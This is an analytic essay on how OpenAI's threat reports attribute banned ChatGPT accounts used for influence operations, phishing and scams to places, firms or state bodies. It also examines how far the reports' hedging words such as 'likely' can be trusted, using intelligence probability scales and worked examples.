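# How OpenAI's threat reports attribute accounts, and how sure they say they are

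## What the reports claim about who is behind an account

OpenAI publishes reports on accounts it has banned for influence operations, hacking, scams and other abuse. The case studies in these reports usually include an attribution, a statement about who is behind the activity. Attributions range from just a country or a language to a named company or a person with ties to a state's police.

The series began in February 2024. That May, OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) covered five covert influence operations, deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind them. Two came from Russia and one each from China, Iran and Israel. By October 2025 the company had reported over 40 networks, according to that month's edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Most reports from this period covered several cases. The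 June 2025 edition, for example, described ten, including a deceptive employment scheme and a text-message scam.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, was still a collection, but the company then moved to reports on one theme or campaign. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published in June, covered two campaigns from the People's Republic of China (PRC). OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published in August, covered a single supposed research institute. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (2026), published in October, paired a Russian case with an Iranian one. The work comes from OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team, or I2. Its principal investigator is Ben Nimmo, according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT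 to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026).

### How a case study is laid out

The standard case study has four sections. The actor section gives the origin of the accounts and any affiliation of the people using them. The behavior section describes what those people did, the completions section describes the text, code or images they got from the model, and the impact section covers the effect. The later 2026 reports followed this format less strictly, with headings such as "Platform operations" in June and "Non-AI activity" in August, but they all kept the actor section.

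That section is often short, and some of the evidence for its claims comes later. In a February 2026 case about articles on African politics, its only sentence on origin is that the account "likely originated in Russia". The behaviour section adds that the user pasted in Russian-language instructions from a manager, and that some of the Facebook pages carrying the content had administrators in Russia and Ukraine.

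For influence operations, the impact section usually includes a rating on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far an operation spread. The Brookings Institution published the scale, and Nimmo wrote a chapter on it for a Carnegie Endowment (2022) collection. Category One is activity on one platform with no sign of breakout. Category Two covers operations on several platforms that fail to reach authentic communities. Category Three covers those that begin to reach such communities, and Category Four covers those that get into the mainstream media. The Russian operation in the October 2026 report was the first that OpenAI rated Category Five, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

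A high rating doesn't indicate how sure OpenAI is about who ran an operation. In October 2025 the company revised its Category Three rating for "Stop News", an operation from Russia, after the French agency VIGINUM and other researchers showed that the operation's apparent partnerships with British websites were probably fictional. That finding concerned the operation's reach and had no bearing on its Russian origin.

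### What OpenAI can and cannot see

OpenAI has the operators' prompts, the model's answers and the files the operators upload. In one of the June 2026 cases, the uploads included a document on strategies for influencing public opinion and for setting up accounts that would escape detection. The company also has the data that come with any online account. Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2024) lists such data for platforms in general, including account creation dates, email addresses and the internet addresses from which users connect. These data can be very important for attribution. In a phishing case from October 2025, someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages.

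OpenAI does not allow access from Russia or China, so operators there use VPNs, which replace the user's internet address with another. This weakens connection data as evidence of who is behind an account.

Users sometimes reveal who they are in their prompts. One user in a Cambodian scam network asked for tax advice and gave "scammer" as an occupation. Bot Mutiny reports that the operators in the October 2026 Russian case mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior, and that in most instances OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign content. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, notes that these internal reports shed light on campaigns not previously attributed to Russia. But people who report to a boss have reasons to exaggerate. OpenAI is similarly cautious about scammers, saying it could not verify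 inputs suggesting that they took in thousands of dollars a day.

OpenAI wrote in its May 2024 report that "we do not always know how content generated by our products is distributed". Investigators search public websites for posts that match the model's output, and sometimes another company gives them a lead, as Meta did in the African case. A match links a ChatGPT account to a post but does not identify who controls the social media account, since one writer can supply many posters. The February 2026 ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, seem to have produced text both for Rybar's own channels and for accounts with no declared connection to it.

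It is harder for OpenAI to establish what happens offline. It could not tell whether the users in one likely Chinese case ever sent American officials the consultancy offers they had drafted. It also could not verify whether a Chinese government entity had used a social media monitoring tool that another user was helping to promote.

### Levels of attribution

The claims in OpenAI's reports about who is behind an account fall into roughly six levels: the operators' language, the place they work from, the type of actor, a named group or network, a state body, and direction by a state. These levels differ greatly in how much they assert, and each needs its own evidence.

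At the lowest level, a report identifies only the operators' language. In October 2025 OpenAI banned a cluster of accounts whose users wrote in Korean. A cluster is a set of accounts that investigators judge to have the same or coordinated operators. The users' activity fitted the time zones UTC+8 and UTC+9, overlapped with activity in a report by the security firm Trellix, and was consistent with what the security community knows of North Korean hackers. OpenAI still described them only as Korean-language operators and wrote that it was "not able to independently make an attribution". This caution is sensible because a language can point to the wrong country. In "Trolling Stone", a February 2026 case about the arrest in Argentina of an alleged Russian cult leader, every user outside Pakistan wrote mainly in Russian, but OpenAI placed those users in Armenia, Uruguay, Argentina and Kazakhstan.

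Origin is the place from which people operate the accounts. OpenAI described one investment scam as "very likely originating in Nigeria". Origin alone does not establish who employs the operators, and it can suggest the wrong country. Two scams in the February 2026 report very likely came from Cambodia, and OpenAI connected them with public reporting on Chinese-led criminal operations there. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that in the October 2026 Russian case, people in Latin America did research for an organisation that Russian operatives appeared to control, apparently without knowing of the Russian involvement.

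The type of actor may be a criminal group, a government office or a firm for hire. OpenAI thought Stop News looked like the work of a marketing company, because its accounts also wrote advertisements for what seemed to be Russian businesses, including unlicensed online gambling. That attribution doesn't identify the company or its client. OpenAI also connected the Pakistani part of Trolling Stone to a for-hire actor, but didn't name the actor or whoever was paying.

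OpenAI's reports sometimes name the organization behind an account. In May 2024 OpenAI identified STOIC, a commercial company in Israel, though it gave the operation a separate nickname "because technically we disrupted the activity, not the company". Many names in this field refer to a pattern of activity rather than a specific organization. UNK_DROPPITCH and UTA0388, for example, are labels that the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity use for hacking groups they track. When OpenAI found accounts that overlapped with both, it had matched them to a known pattern of activity, which helps other investigators but does not show who the users work for. The targets, among them Taiwan's semiconductor sector, suited the needs of Chinese intelligence, but OpenAI did not name an agency.

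When a user is linked to a state body, it can be hard to tell whether they are acting for it or on their own. An official may use ChatGPT for help with a document without having been ordered to. In February 2026 OpenAI wrote of "an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement". In October 2025 it described several users with apparent links to Chinese government entities, and added that their use seemed "individual rather than institutional".

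This distinction is easily lost when others describe the reports. The Axios headline describes Chinese law enforcement itself as trying to use ChatGPT. OpenAI has made the same slip with one of its own cases. In October 2025, it reported that a user "likely connected to a government entity" wanted help with a proposal for tracking the travel of people classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk. By June 2026, it was writing that "Chinese government entities" had asked for this help, without mentioning new evidence.

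State direction means that a government ordered or steered the activity, and OpenAI comes close to claiming this in two of the 2026 cases. The law enforcement user edited status reports which suggested that Chinese law enforcement had launched a campaign against Japan's prime minister without using ChatGPT. OpenAI found online activity consistent with some of the tactics in those reports, but its knowledge of who gave the orders rests largely on what the user wrote. In June 2026 it judged that one cluster's operators were likely a social media team at a private Chinese technology company working for provincial-level government clients. This describes the company's customers without specifying a province or office, and it leaves open whether the client or the company chose to target American debates about data centres.

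OpenAI claimed less about the other June cluster. It said the accounts were likely supporting activities in line with the interests of the Chinese Communist Party, but it "could not establish the operators' precise institutional affiliation". Officials, contractors and volunteers can all produce material that suits a government.

### Two frameworks

Scholars had described this problem well before OpenAI began its series. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) separates three kinds of question about computer intrusions. The technical question is how the intrusion happened. The operational question is what the attack was, including its overall architecture and the attacker's profile. The strategic questions are who is responsible and why. Forensic traces can often show how an intrusion happened, but investigators have to form and test hypotheses about the motive. Uncertainty is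 therefore likely to increase from the technical level to the strategic, and more technical detail does not necessarily make the strategic answers any firmer.

The October 2025 phishing case shows all three levels. The shared email address is a technical finding. The operators' routine of sending polite messages from invented academics and conference organisers is operational, and the suggestion that they served Chinese intelligence is strategic. An analyst can be nearly certain about the email address and much less certain about the link to Chinese intelligence, so Rid and Buchanan treat attribution as a matter of degree rather than as either solved or unsolved.

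Pamment and Smith (2022), in *Attributing Information Influence Operations*, argue that attributing influence operations requires a different approach from attributing hacking. Real people repeat propaganda and add to it in public debate, so the originator is hard to isolate. Their framework, which Microsoft's model cites, has three types of evidence. Technical evidence consists of digital traces such as domain ownership and internet addresses. Behavioural evidence is how accounts act, such as when they post and whose posts they share. Contextual evidence covers the content, the political setting and who benefits. They warn that asking who benefits can mislead, because an actor can design an operation to look like someone else's. They also include a legal and ethical assessment, which affects whether an organisation publishes an attribution and how it words it.

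Evidence for an attribution can come from public sources, proprietary company data, or classified intelligence. OpenAI uses proprietary data and supplements it with research in public material. Pamment and Smith think that private companies can have the technical data for a strong attribution. They also point out that these companies see little beyond their own services, and that commercial and geopolitical interests can influence the decision to attribute. Outsiders still depend heavily on these companies. Of 59 research reports that Pamment and Smith reviewed, only 19 made their own attribution, while 26 cited someone else's and ten added evidence to an outside one.

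They also criticize phrases such as "individuals associated with", which soften an accusation against a government and are not always clear. OpenAI describes its Chinese law enforcement user in almost the same words. They also argue that some vagueness is deliberate and defensible. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm, did not belong to the Russian government but probably acted on its behalf or under its instructions, and careful wording can describe such a tie without overstating the public evidence. A follow-up, NATO StratCom COE's *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (2026), tests the framework on real cases and has separate sections on confidence intervals and on a spectrum of state responsibility.

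## How accounts are tied to a place, a firm or a known group

At an online event in June 2026, OpenAI investigators listed some of the signals they use: the language a user writes in, their time zone, the subjects they focus on, and what else they tell the model about themselves. They also said that they test competing explanations, such as that a suspect is just commenting on politics in their own country, and have to present a case internally for approval. Testing competing explanations in this way protects innocent users, but it does less to distinguish between two possible culprits, such as a police office and a company working for it. To do that, investigators need to ask how well each piece of evidence would fit somebody else.

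### Language, working hours and VPNs

In "Silver Lining Playbook", a case from February 2026, a small set of accounts drafted emails inviting state-level US officials and policy analysts to paid consultations. The supposed senders worked for Nimbus Hub Consulting, a company in Hong Kong. But the users wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese characters, which are standard in mainland China, while Hong Kong typically uses Traditional ones. OpenAI took this as a sign that the users were on the mainland.

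The use of Simplified characters is decent evidence against an ordinary Hong Kong office, but many people from the mainland work in Hong Kong, and Singapore also uses Simplified characters. OpenAI also noted that the accounts were mostly active during mainland business hours, but Hong Kong, Taiwan and Singapore are on the same time as the mainland. The hours make Europe or America less likely but don't help distinguish Shanghai from Hong Kong. One account drafted an email in the name of a Shanghai public relations organisation, but these users were inventing identities, so that could have been another false one.

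A similar clue points to a different answer in an earlier case, "VAGue Focus", from the June 2025 report. The case involved a consultancy supposedly in Turkey. OpenAI found the Chinese characters for "contact us" in a menu on the English version of the consultancy's website. The characters are Traditional, although the operators mostly kept mainland business hours and OpenAI judged that they were likely in China. The characters could have come from a website template as easily as from an author from Taiwan or Hong Kong.

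It is harder to disguise when people write prompts than when their posts appear, because software can schedule posts. Meta noted in 2022 that one Chinese network posted during the Chinese working day. By June 2025, operators in the same network, which OpenAI called "Uncle Spam", were asking ChatGPT for the best times to post.

OpenAI often mentions VPN use alongside language and hours of activity, but VPN use is weak evidence of which country a user is in. Evidence supports one country over another only if it is more likely to appear when the operators are in the first. Operators in China, Russia and North Korea all need some way to hide their location, because OpenAI blocks those countries. If nearly all operators in China and Russia use VPNs, then VPN use gives no reason to prefer one country over the other. It does make a blocked country somewhat more likely than a permitted one, though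 plenty of people in permitted countries use VPNs for work or privacy.

Language errors can reveal more about where a text comes from than the choice of language does. In August 2026 OpenAI reported on accounts, very likely from Russia, that promoted the International Burke Institute (IBI), a self-described "expert community" with an address in Israel. An article on the IBI website called Germany's coalition of socialists, liberals and greens "the Svetofor coalition". Germans call it the traffic-light coalition, and "svetofor" means traffic light in Russian and, according to OpenAI, several other Slavic languages. OpenAI concluded that the article was probably a machine translation from a Slavic language.

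An imitator could plant such a mistake, but it would be an obscure way to frame Russia. A bigger problem is that the error reveals the language of a text, not where its author is, and Israel has a large Russian-speaking population. OpenAI's models also didn't generate the article, so its author may not have been one of the ChatGPT users. The published evidence about those users is more direct, because they prompted in Russian and told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clues that they were Russian.

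### Shared addresses and networks

In the October 2025 case "Phish and Scripts", the same email address was behind a ChatGPT account and, reportedly, phishing messages. This match is more useful evidence than a shared language, because far fewer people share an email address than a language.

The ChatGPT accounts probably didn't belong to victims of mailbox theft, although hackers do sometimes send phishing messages from stolen mailboxes. The users were writing phishing emails themselves, and details of their code overlapped with malware that Volexity calls GOVERSHELL and Proofpoint calls HealthKick, which a theft victim would be unlikely to develop.

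The address still ties only part of the cluster to the phishing. OpenAI reported the match for "at least one case". Linking the other accounts to the same group requires some other connection, which OpenAI did not describe. Similar code is weaker evidence than a shared address, since programmers copy and share code.

Several groups can use the same network. In June 2025 OpenAI banned accounts that used infrastructure related to Vixen Panda and Keyhole Panda, two hacking groups that others had publicly attributed to China. Because the activity came from the same networks, OpenAI sorted it into subsets by what the users were doing.

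Online assets also change owners. In the February 2026 case about African politics, the operators' text appeared on a Facebook Page called "Kenya Watchtower". The Page was originally called "Farmtown5", and OpenAI thought the operation had acquired it from an unrelated supplier. If so, tracing the Page to its creator would not have identified the operators.

### Matching generated text to public posts

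The "Fish Food" case in the February 2026 report shows what OpenAI can learn by searching online for its models' output. The ChatGPT accounts had links to Rybar, which The Record, a cybersecurity news site, describes as a pro-Kremlin media outlet. The main user generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them, each on a different X account. One of its investigators later recalled that all six had appeared within about half a day. OpenAI also found four Telegram posts that matched another batch of comments. Two of these quoted the other two, so one user had generated what looked like an exchange between separate people.

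One match could be a coincidence, especially for a short slogan, but not six from a single batch. Strangers also could not have copied the tweets before anyone had published them. So either the ChatGPT user ran the X accounts, or the text passed from that user to whoever did.

But OpenAI could not confirm how the user's text reached the six accounts, which sometimes also posted material that its models had not written. The user might have controlled all six, sold comments to their owners, or shared comments in a group chat where sympathisers looked for things to post. The size of the operation depends heavily on which of these happened. The account with the most-viewed tweet had over 600,000 followers and the one with the least-viewed tweet had 827, so it would be rash to assume that one person had built them all.

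The connection with Rybar is stronger. Rybar's branded accounts and main website published text from these ChatGPT users, so someone with access to those channels must have had it. The main user also asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services that Rybar could offer clients, including a network of amplifiers, and to edit a proposal for what appeared to be an election interference team in Africa. The most expensive plan had an estimated annual budget of up to $600,000. These requests look like the work of an employee or a close contractor, and OpenAI's phrase "linked to" covers both. OpenAI placed only "at least some" of the accounts in Russia, and it found no activity on the ground in Africa that matched the proposals.

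### What users write about themselves

The February 2026 case about Chinese "cyber special operations", a term OpenAI took from the user, depends heavily on the user's own documents. In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia and soon afterwards became prime minister. The draft plan included attacks on her over her stance on immigration, the cost of living, her supposed far-right leanings and US tariffs. ChatGPT refused to help. At the end of October the user asked it to polish a status report that covered most of the same topics. According to the report, the operation had launched several hashtags, including one that means "right-wing symbiont".

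OpenAI searched for this hashtag and found a small number of posts from late October on X, Blogspot and the art-sharing site Pixiv. The posts carried memes about Takaichi's supposed far-right connections and the effects of US tariffs. The accounts' creation dates also clustered around late October.

Few outsiders would have noticed the campaign, because the tweets typically had no engagement and the most-viewed meme on Pixiv had 108 views. The user could still have been taking credit for someone else's work, since the hashtag was probably already public when the user gave ChatGPT the status report. The draft plan is stronger evidence that the user was involved, because it is hard to see how an outsider could have described the campaign's themes about two weeks before the posts appeared.

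A different document provided a link to Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese influence network. The user claimed that the "cyber special operations" teams had made a website exposing personal information about more than 20 dissidents, and described the site as a "pro-Japan exhibition hall". That phrase is the logo of Revealscum, a site OpenAI had connected with Spamouflage in May 2024 after people in the network used OpenAI's models to debug code for it. Meta had earlier attributed Spamouflage to individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement.

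This evidence links the user to the website, the website to Spamouflage, and Spamouflage to the police. The first link is the weakest. Anyone who visited the site could see its logo, so knowing the phrase does not prove that the user's colleagues built it. One X account offers some further support. It posted five tweets with the anti-Takaichi hashtag in November. Its only earlier activity was nine replies in January attacking the Chinese dissident Li Ying, known as Teacher Li, and the human rights group Safeguard Defenders. The user had described operations against both.

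Some of the other matches are less impressive. The user claimed that operators had spread false reports of the death of Jie Lijian, another dissident. OpenAI found an X account that posed as his funeral committee and had published an obituary in August 2023. But Voice of America's Chinese service had reported on the false obituaries that October, so by 2025 anyone could have known about them. OpenAI acknowledged it could not directly attribute the X account to a specific operation.

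OpenAI could not verify several of the larger claims:

- The user wrote that teams in their province had experimented with Chinese AI models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5.
- The user claimed that thousands of abusive reports had led X to restrict the account of a critic, Hui Bo. X had indeed restricted it, but OpenAI could not confirm whether anyone had sent the reports.
- Operators supposedly disguised themselves as US immigration officials to warn a dissident, and forged documents from a US county court.
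- One report put the number of operators in the user's province at 300.

OpenAI wrote that it could not "prove or disprove" all the claims, since checking some would require data from other platforms and others concerned offline activity. Its summary still described an effort that appeared to involve at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, figures that come from the user's own reports. The hashtag is evidence that the Takaichi campaign existed, but not of the whole programme's size.

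Claims about an employer are particularly hard to check. In "Sneer Review", a June 2025 case, one user said in a prompt that they worked for the Chinese Propaganda Department, but OpenAI had no independent evidence of this. The same network had drafted a performance review describing how it set up and ran its accounts, and the behaviour OpenAI saw on social media closely matched it. So the review was probably genuine, but the match does not show who commissioned it.

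### Links between networks

In "Tech and Tariffs", one of the two June 2026 cases, OpenAI inferred a connection with the police from the users' vocabulary. They asked for assessments of the public opinion risks of protests, school bullying, petitioning, traffic enforcement and crowd movements in Shanghai. OpenAI considered these terms consistent with use by people associated with China's public security system. One user also described the social media accounts they ran as a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood platforms with comments.

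OpenAI was right not to specify the users' institution. A police officer and an employee of a company that sells monitoring services to the police would both write like this. The term "water army" is even less specific, since commercial marketers can run one too.

The company was bolder in connecting the cluster with another group of X accounts, which falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised, an accusation in which OpenAI had an obvious interest. None of these accounts appeared to have posted text from its models. The evidence was in how they behaved:

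- Some of them reposted a ChatGPT-generated post from the "Tech and Tariffs" network about US intelligence agencies hacking mobile phone networks.
- On another occasion, accounts from both groups quoted the same tweet by an unrelated user within a few hours of each other.
- All the accounts that quoted this tweet dated from late 2025, had few or no followers, and appeared inauthentic.

Any one of these signs could be a coincidence. Together they make coordination likely, but a shared supplier can produce it. A seller of fake accounts may create them in batches, which would give them similar ages, and may use the same accounts to promote posts for several customers. The pattern is therefore better evidence that the same people ran the accounts than that the same client ordered both campaigns.

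OpenAI was more cautious about shared images. An X account in "Tech and Tariffs" and accounts in an earlier Chinese operation, "Nine-emdash Line", had shared the same pictures of the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos. OpenAI called this "insufficient to conclusively establish a connection". Anyone can copy a picture that is already online. The earlier operation had resembled Spamouflage, but OpenAI found no technical links between those two either.

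### When OpenAI names a company

In "Data Center Bandwagon", the other June 2026 case, suspected employees of a Chinese technology company wrote comments blaming American data centres for rising electricity bills. They prompted in Simplified Chinese, and an investigator said at the June event that they worked Beijing business hours, which the written report doesn't mention. Neither fact identifies an employer, but the investigator also mentioned unspecified "indications" of a link to the company, and said the users' work reports suggested it was working for provincial government entities. The link to those clients is less certain than the link to the company, because a contractor may exaggerate its government connections.

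OpenAI evidently suspects a specific company. The investigator described entering the company's name into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and asking for a background report from Chinese-language sources. But the published case study omits the name, so neither outside researchers nor the company can dispute the identification.

OpenAI wrote that the activity in "High Five", a June 2025 case about Philippine politics, "was connected to Comm&Sense Inc", a marketing company in the Philippines. The users had generated large numbers of short comments praising President Marcos or criticising Vice-President Sara Duterte. They had also drafted sales pitches in which they said the operation had created five TikTok channels to promote the president's agenda. OpenAI found the five channels, which posted the same videos with different captions. Dozens of TikTok accounts with zero to ten followers had posted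 the generated comments under the videos.

This is good evidence that whoever wrote the pitches was involved in the campaign. The users' other marketing material also suggests a public relations firm with several clients. However, the published evidence does not distinguish Comm&Sense from its competitors. The pitches may have carried the company's name, or the account data may have identified it, but OpenAI did not say. OpenAI also did not name the client, and praise for Marcos does not show that he or his office paid for the campaign. The Philippine Inquirer's *OpenAI bans PH users behind pro-gov't drive* reports that Comm&Sense had not responded to a request for comment by publication.

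The International Burke Institute responded in a statement quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*. It rejected the idea that it was not a legitimate think tank and argued that other people's use of its name or publications was not in itself evidence of "cooperation, coordination, funding, or a common underlying purpose".

This is generally right because an organisation cannot control who promotes it. But some of the Russian ChatGPT users' text appeared on accounts with the institute's name and logo, and its Substack account posted their replies to other writers. Unless those accounts were impersonating the institute, somebody who ran its social media was working with the ChatGPT users or was one of them.

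OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the supposed experts on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. One on migration carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science. After OpenAI published its findings, the credit on the site changed to one of the real authors. Susan Ariel Aaronson, a George Washington University professor whom the site listed as an expert, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that she had no association with the institute.

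These discoveries weaken the institute's claim to be a legitimate think tank, but plagiarism does not show who runs it. Online traces suggest a handful of real people in Israel represented the institute at conferences and when submitting articles. Those people may have known about the operators in Russia, hired them as marketers, or been unaware of them. OpenAI wrote that it could not determine how the two groups were related.

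## What "likely" and similar words tell the reader

OpenAI wrote that the accounts of the International Burke Institute's online promoters "very likely" came from Russia, but it was less sure of the promoters' ties to the institute. Analysts call words such as "likely" estimative language because they express how probable the writer thinks a claim is. OpenAI did not define these words in its reports from October 2025 and February, June, July and August 2026, so readers have to work out their meaning from the cases where OpenAI uses them.

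### The wording of the actor sections

OpenAI's wording ranges from plain statements to "consistent with". The table includes two cases not discussed earlier. OpenAI's *Iranian influence nexus* (February 2025) covers five accounts that wrote tweets and articles for outlets of known Iranian operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) covers a scam network in Cambodia. The October 2025 scams had no actor section, so their wording in the table comes from the main text. For the two October 2026 operations, "appears" is Antoniuk's wording and may differ from OpenAI's.

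| Wording | Claim | Case |
|---|---|---|
| No hedge | From Russia | "Stop News", October 2025 |
| Very likely | From Nigeria | Investment scam, October 2025 |
| Very likely | From Cambodia | Two scams, February 2026; scam network, July 2026 |
| Very likely | From Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay | "Trolling Stone", February 2026 |
| Very likely | From Russia | International Burke Institute, August 2026 |
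| Highly likely | In Myanmar | Scam centre, October 2025 |
| Likely | From China | "VAGue Focus", June 2025; "Silver Lining Playbook", February 2026; both June 2026 cases |
| Likely | From Russia | African politics case ("No Bell") and at least some "Fish Food" accounts, February 2026 |
| Likely | From Argentina and Kazakhstan | "Trolling Stone", February 2026 |
| Likely | In or around the city of Poipet | Cambodian scam network, July 2026 |
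| Appears | Affiliated with Russian-speaking criminal groups | Malware developer, October 2025 |
| Appears | From Russia; from Iran | "Dark Clark"; "Bogus Bylines", October 2026 |
| Potentially | Affiliated with an operation from China | "Nine-emdash Line", October 2025 |
| Consistent with | North Korean hackers | Korean-language operators, October 2025 |
| Consistent with | Serving Chinese intelligence | "Phish and Scripts", October 2025 |
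| Linked to | Known Iranian operations | Iranian case, February 2025 |
| Linked to | Rybar | "Fish Food", February 2026 |
| Linked to | A person associated with Chinese law enforcement | "Cyber special operations", February 2026 |
| Connected to | Comm&Sense; an unnamed for-hire actor | "High Five", June 2025; "Trolling Stone", February 2026 |

"Very likely" presumably means more than "likely", because OpenAI sometimes uses both in one sentence. In July 2026, for example, it wrote that the scam network very likely originated in Cambodia and was likely operating in or around Poipet. The weaker term fits the city because Poipet is in Cambodia, so the network can't be more likely to be in Poipet than in Cambodia. In another case, OpenAI used "highly likely" for the scam centre in Myanmar and "very likely" for the Nigerian scam in the same report, and it is less clear whether those two terms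 differ.

Several of the other phrases give no probability. "Linked to" means connected in some unspecified way. In the February 2025 case, OpenAI wrote that the accounts' output appeared on assets "publicly linked to known Iranian influence operations". OpenAI was relying on other people's research into the assets, and the phrase doesn't show whether the ChatGPT users belonged to those operations or just supplied them. "Consistent with" is weaker than "linked to", because the same evidence can be consistent with several explanations.

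### The American and British scales

Intelligence agencies have tried to make such words more precise by attaching percentages to them. The US standard is Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets rules for analysis across the country's intelligence agencies. British analysts use a scale called the probability yardstick.

| US term | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
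| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

The American and British scales mostly agree, though the British one leaves gaps between its bands. OpenAI has used both the American term "very likely" and the British term "highly likely" in one report, so it does not seem to follow either scale strictly.

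The scales still show how much doubt these words can allow. If OpenAI did use the American bands, and its judgements were well calibrated, between one and four of every 20 "very likely" claims would be wrong, and between four and nine of every 20 "likely" claims. Most of the attributions to China in the table are only "likely".

A single "likely" can also cover several claims at once. OpenAI judged, for example, that the "Data Center Bandwagon" operators likely worked for a private Chinese company with provincial government clients. Suppose, with made-up figures, that there is an 80% chance they worked for a private Chinese company and, if they did, a 60% chance the company had provincial government clients. The chance that both are true is then 48%, which is too low for "likely" on either scale. OpenAI may have meant that the whole description was likely, or only that each part was.

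Directive 203 also separates likelihood from confidence, which rates how good the evidence behind a judgement is. An analyst can have high confidence that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. An analyst with one untested source might think a claim 75% probable but have low confidence in that figure, because the next piece of evidence could easily change it. The directive tells analysts not to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. OpenAI's actor sections give no confidence levels, so readers can't tell whether "likely" reflects a lot of mixed evidence or very little evidence.

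### Whether printing numbers helps

Readers may not use a scale even when it is published. Wintle and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal Probabilities*, tested this in an online experiment with 924 people. They read statements containing the terms from Directive 203 and gave the numbers they thought the terms stood for. One group saw the official range in brackets after each term, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". Another could click to open the full table, a third could see the range by moving the mouse over the term, and a control group got no guidance.

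Only the brackets helped much. On average, 66% of that group's interpretations matched the official ranges, compared with 32% in the control group. So a glossary at the back of a threat report would probably help little, and many readers would still misinterpret the words even with numbers printed next to them. The participants weren't reading threat reports, and people who read them for a living may interpret the words more accurately. But readers of OpenAI's reports are worse off than the control group in one respect, because OpenAI has not published any ranges.

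### A worked example

Small differences in how investigators combine evidence can change the word they should use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that investigators begin with even odds that a group of users is in mainland China. They then find that the users write in Simplified Chinese and keep mainland office hours, each of which is three times as probable if the users are on the mainland as if they are elsewhere.

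If the two signals are independent, the investigators can multiply the odds. Odds of one to one become three to one after the language evidence and nine to one after the hours. That is a probability of 90%, which is "very likely" on the American scale.

But suppose the only other place people writing in Simplified Chinese could realistically be is Singapore, which is in the same time zone as the mainland. Once the investigators know the language, the hours add no information. The odds stay at three to one, or 75%, and the right word is "likely". "Very likely" starts at 80%, or four to one, so a little independent information from the hours would be enough to justify it.

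The result also depends on the investigators' starting estimate. If they had initially put the chance that the users were on the mainland at only 25%, two fully independent signals would raise it to 75%. OpenAI publishes neither its starting assumptions nor how much weight it gives each signal, so a reader can't repeat the calculation for a real case.

### "Trolling Stone" and the value of a second source

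"Trolling Stone" is a rare case in which OpenAI rated several places differently and published evidence that might explain the ratings. The operation defended Konstantin Rudnev, the alleged cult leader arrested in Argentina. It ran six Facebook Pages, all registered on 14 and 15 October 2025, that posed as Argentine news outlets. Four displayed the countries where their administrators worked. According to OpenAI, three listed Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan, and the fourth listed Pakistan and Uruguay.

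These are the three countries that OpenAI rated "very likely". Argentina and Kazakhstan, which it rated "likely", did not appear in the Facebook settings. That would be a sensible reason for the different ratings, but OpenAI does not say it was the reason. Because the settings come from Facebook's data, they can be closer to independent evidence than a second clue from the same ChatGPT account. They are still not fully independent, because an operator who used the same VPN for both services could mislead both companies in the same way.

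At least one of the Pages claimed to have its editorial office in Argentina, so the operators had a motive to appear to be there. That may also have been a reason to doubt the Argentine location, but it would not explain the lower rating for Kazakhstan.

"No Bell", from the same report, fits the pattern less well. The user's manager wrote in Russian, and some of the administrators of the operation's Facebook Pages were in Russia. Many of its articles appeared under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no credible evidence that he existed, and his photograph matched one on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg. Even so, OpenAI rated Russia only "likely". This may be because the Pages also listed Ukraine, or because the user wrote mainly in English and anyone can steal a photograph. Support from Facebook's settings does not seem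 to guarantee a "very likely".

### When the evidence fits but OpenAI declines to attribute

The Korean-language operators of October 2025 resembled hackers whom Trellix had linked to phishing attacks on South Korean diplomatic missions. Those hackers used malware called XenoRAT and controlled it through the code-sharing site GitHub. The ChatGPT users drafted phishing emails in Korean, often about cryptocurrency, and experimented with GitHub and with ways to extract passwords from browsers. Many of their accounts were active in the same narrow periods, and each seemed to have its own task. But OpenAI found no evidence that its models had produced the malware in Trellix's report.

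OpenAI had good reason to write "consistent with" and decline to attribute the accounts. North and South Korea share a language and a time zone, so neither clue distinguishes them. The main reason to suspect North Korea was the overlap with Trellix's work. If OpenAI had named North Korea on that basis, readers might have counted the two companies' findings as separate evidence, when one relied largely on the other. Office hours that only repeat what the language has already shown create the same risk of double counting.

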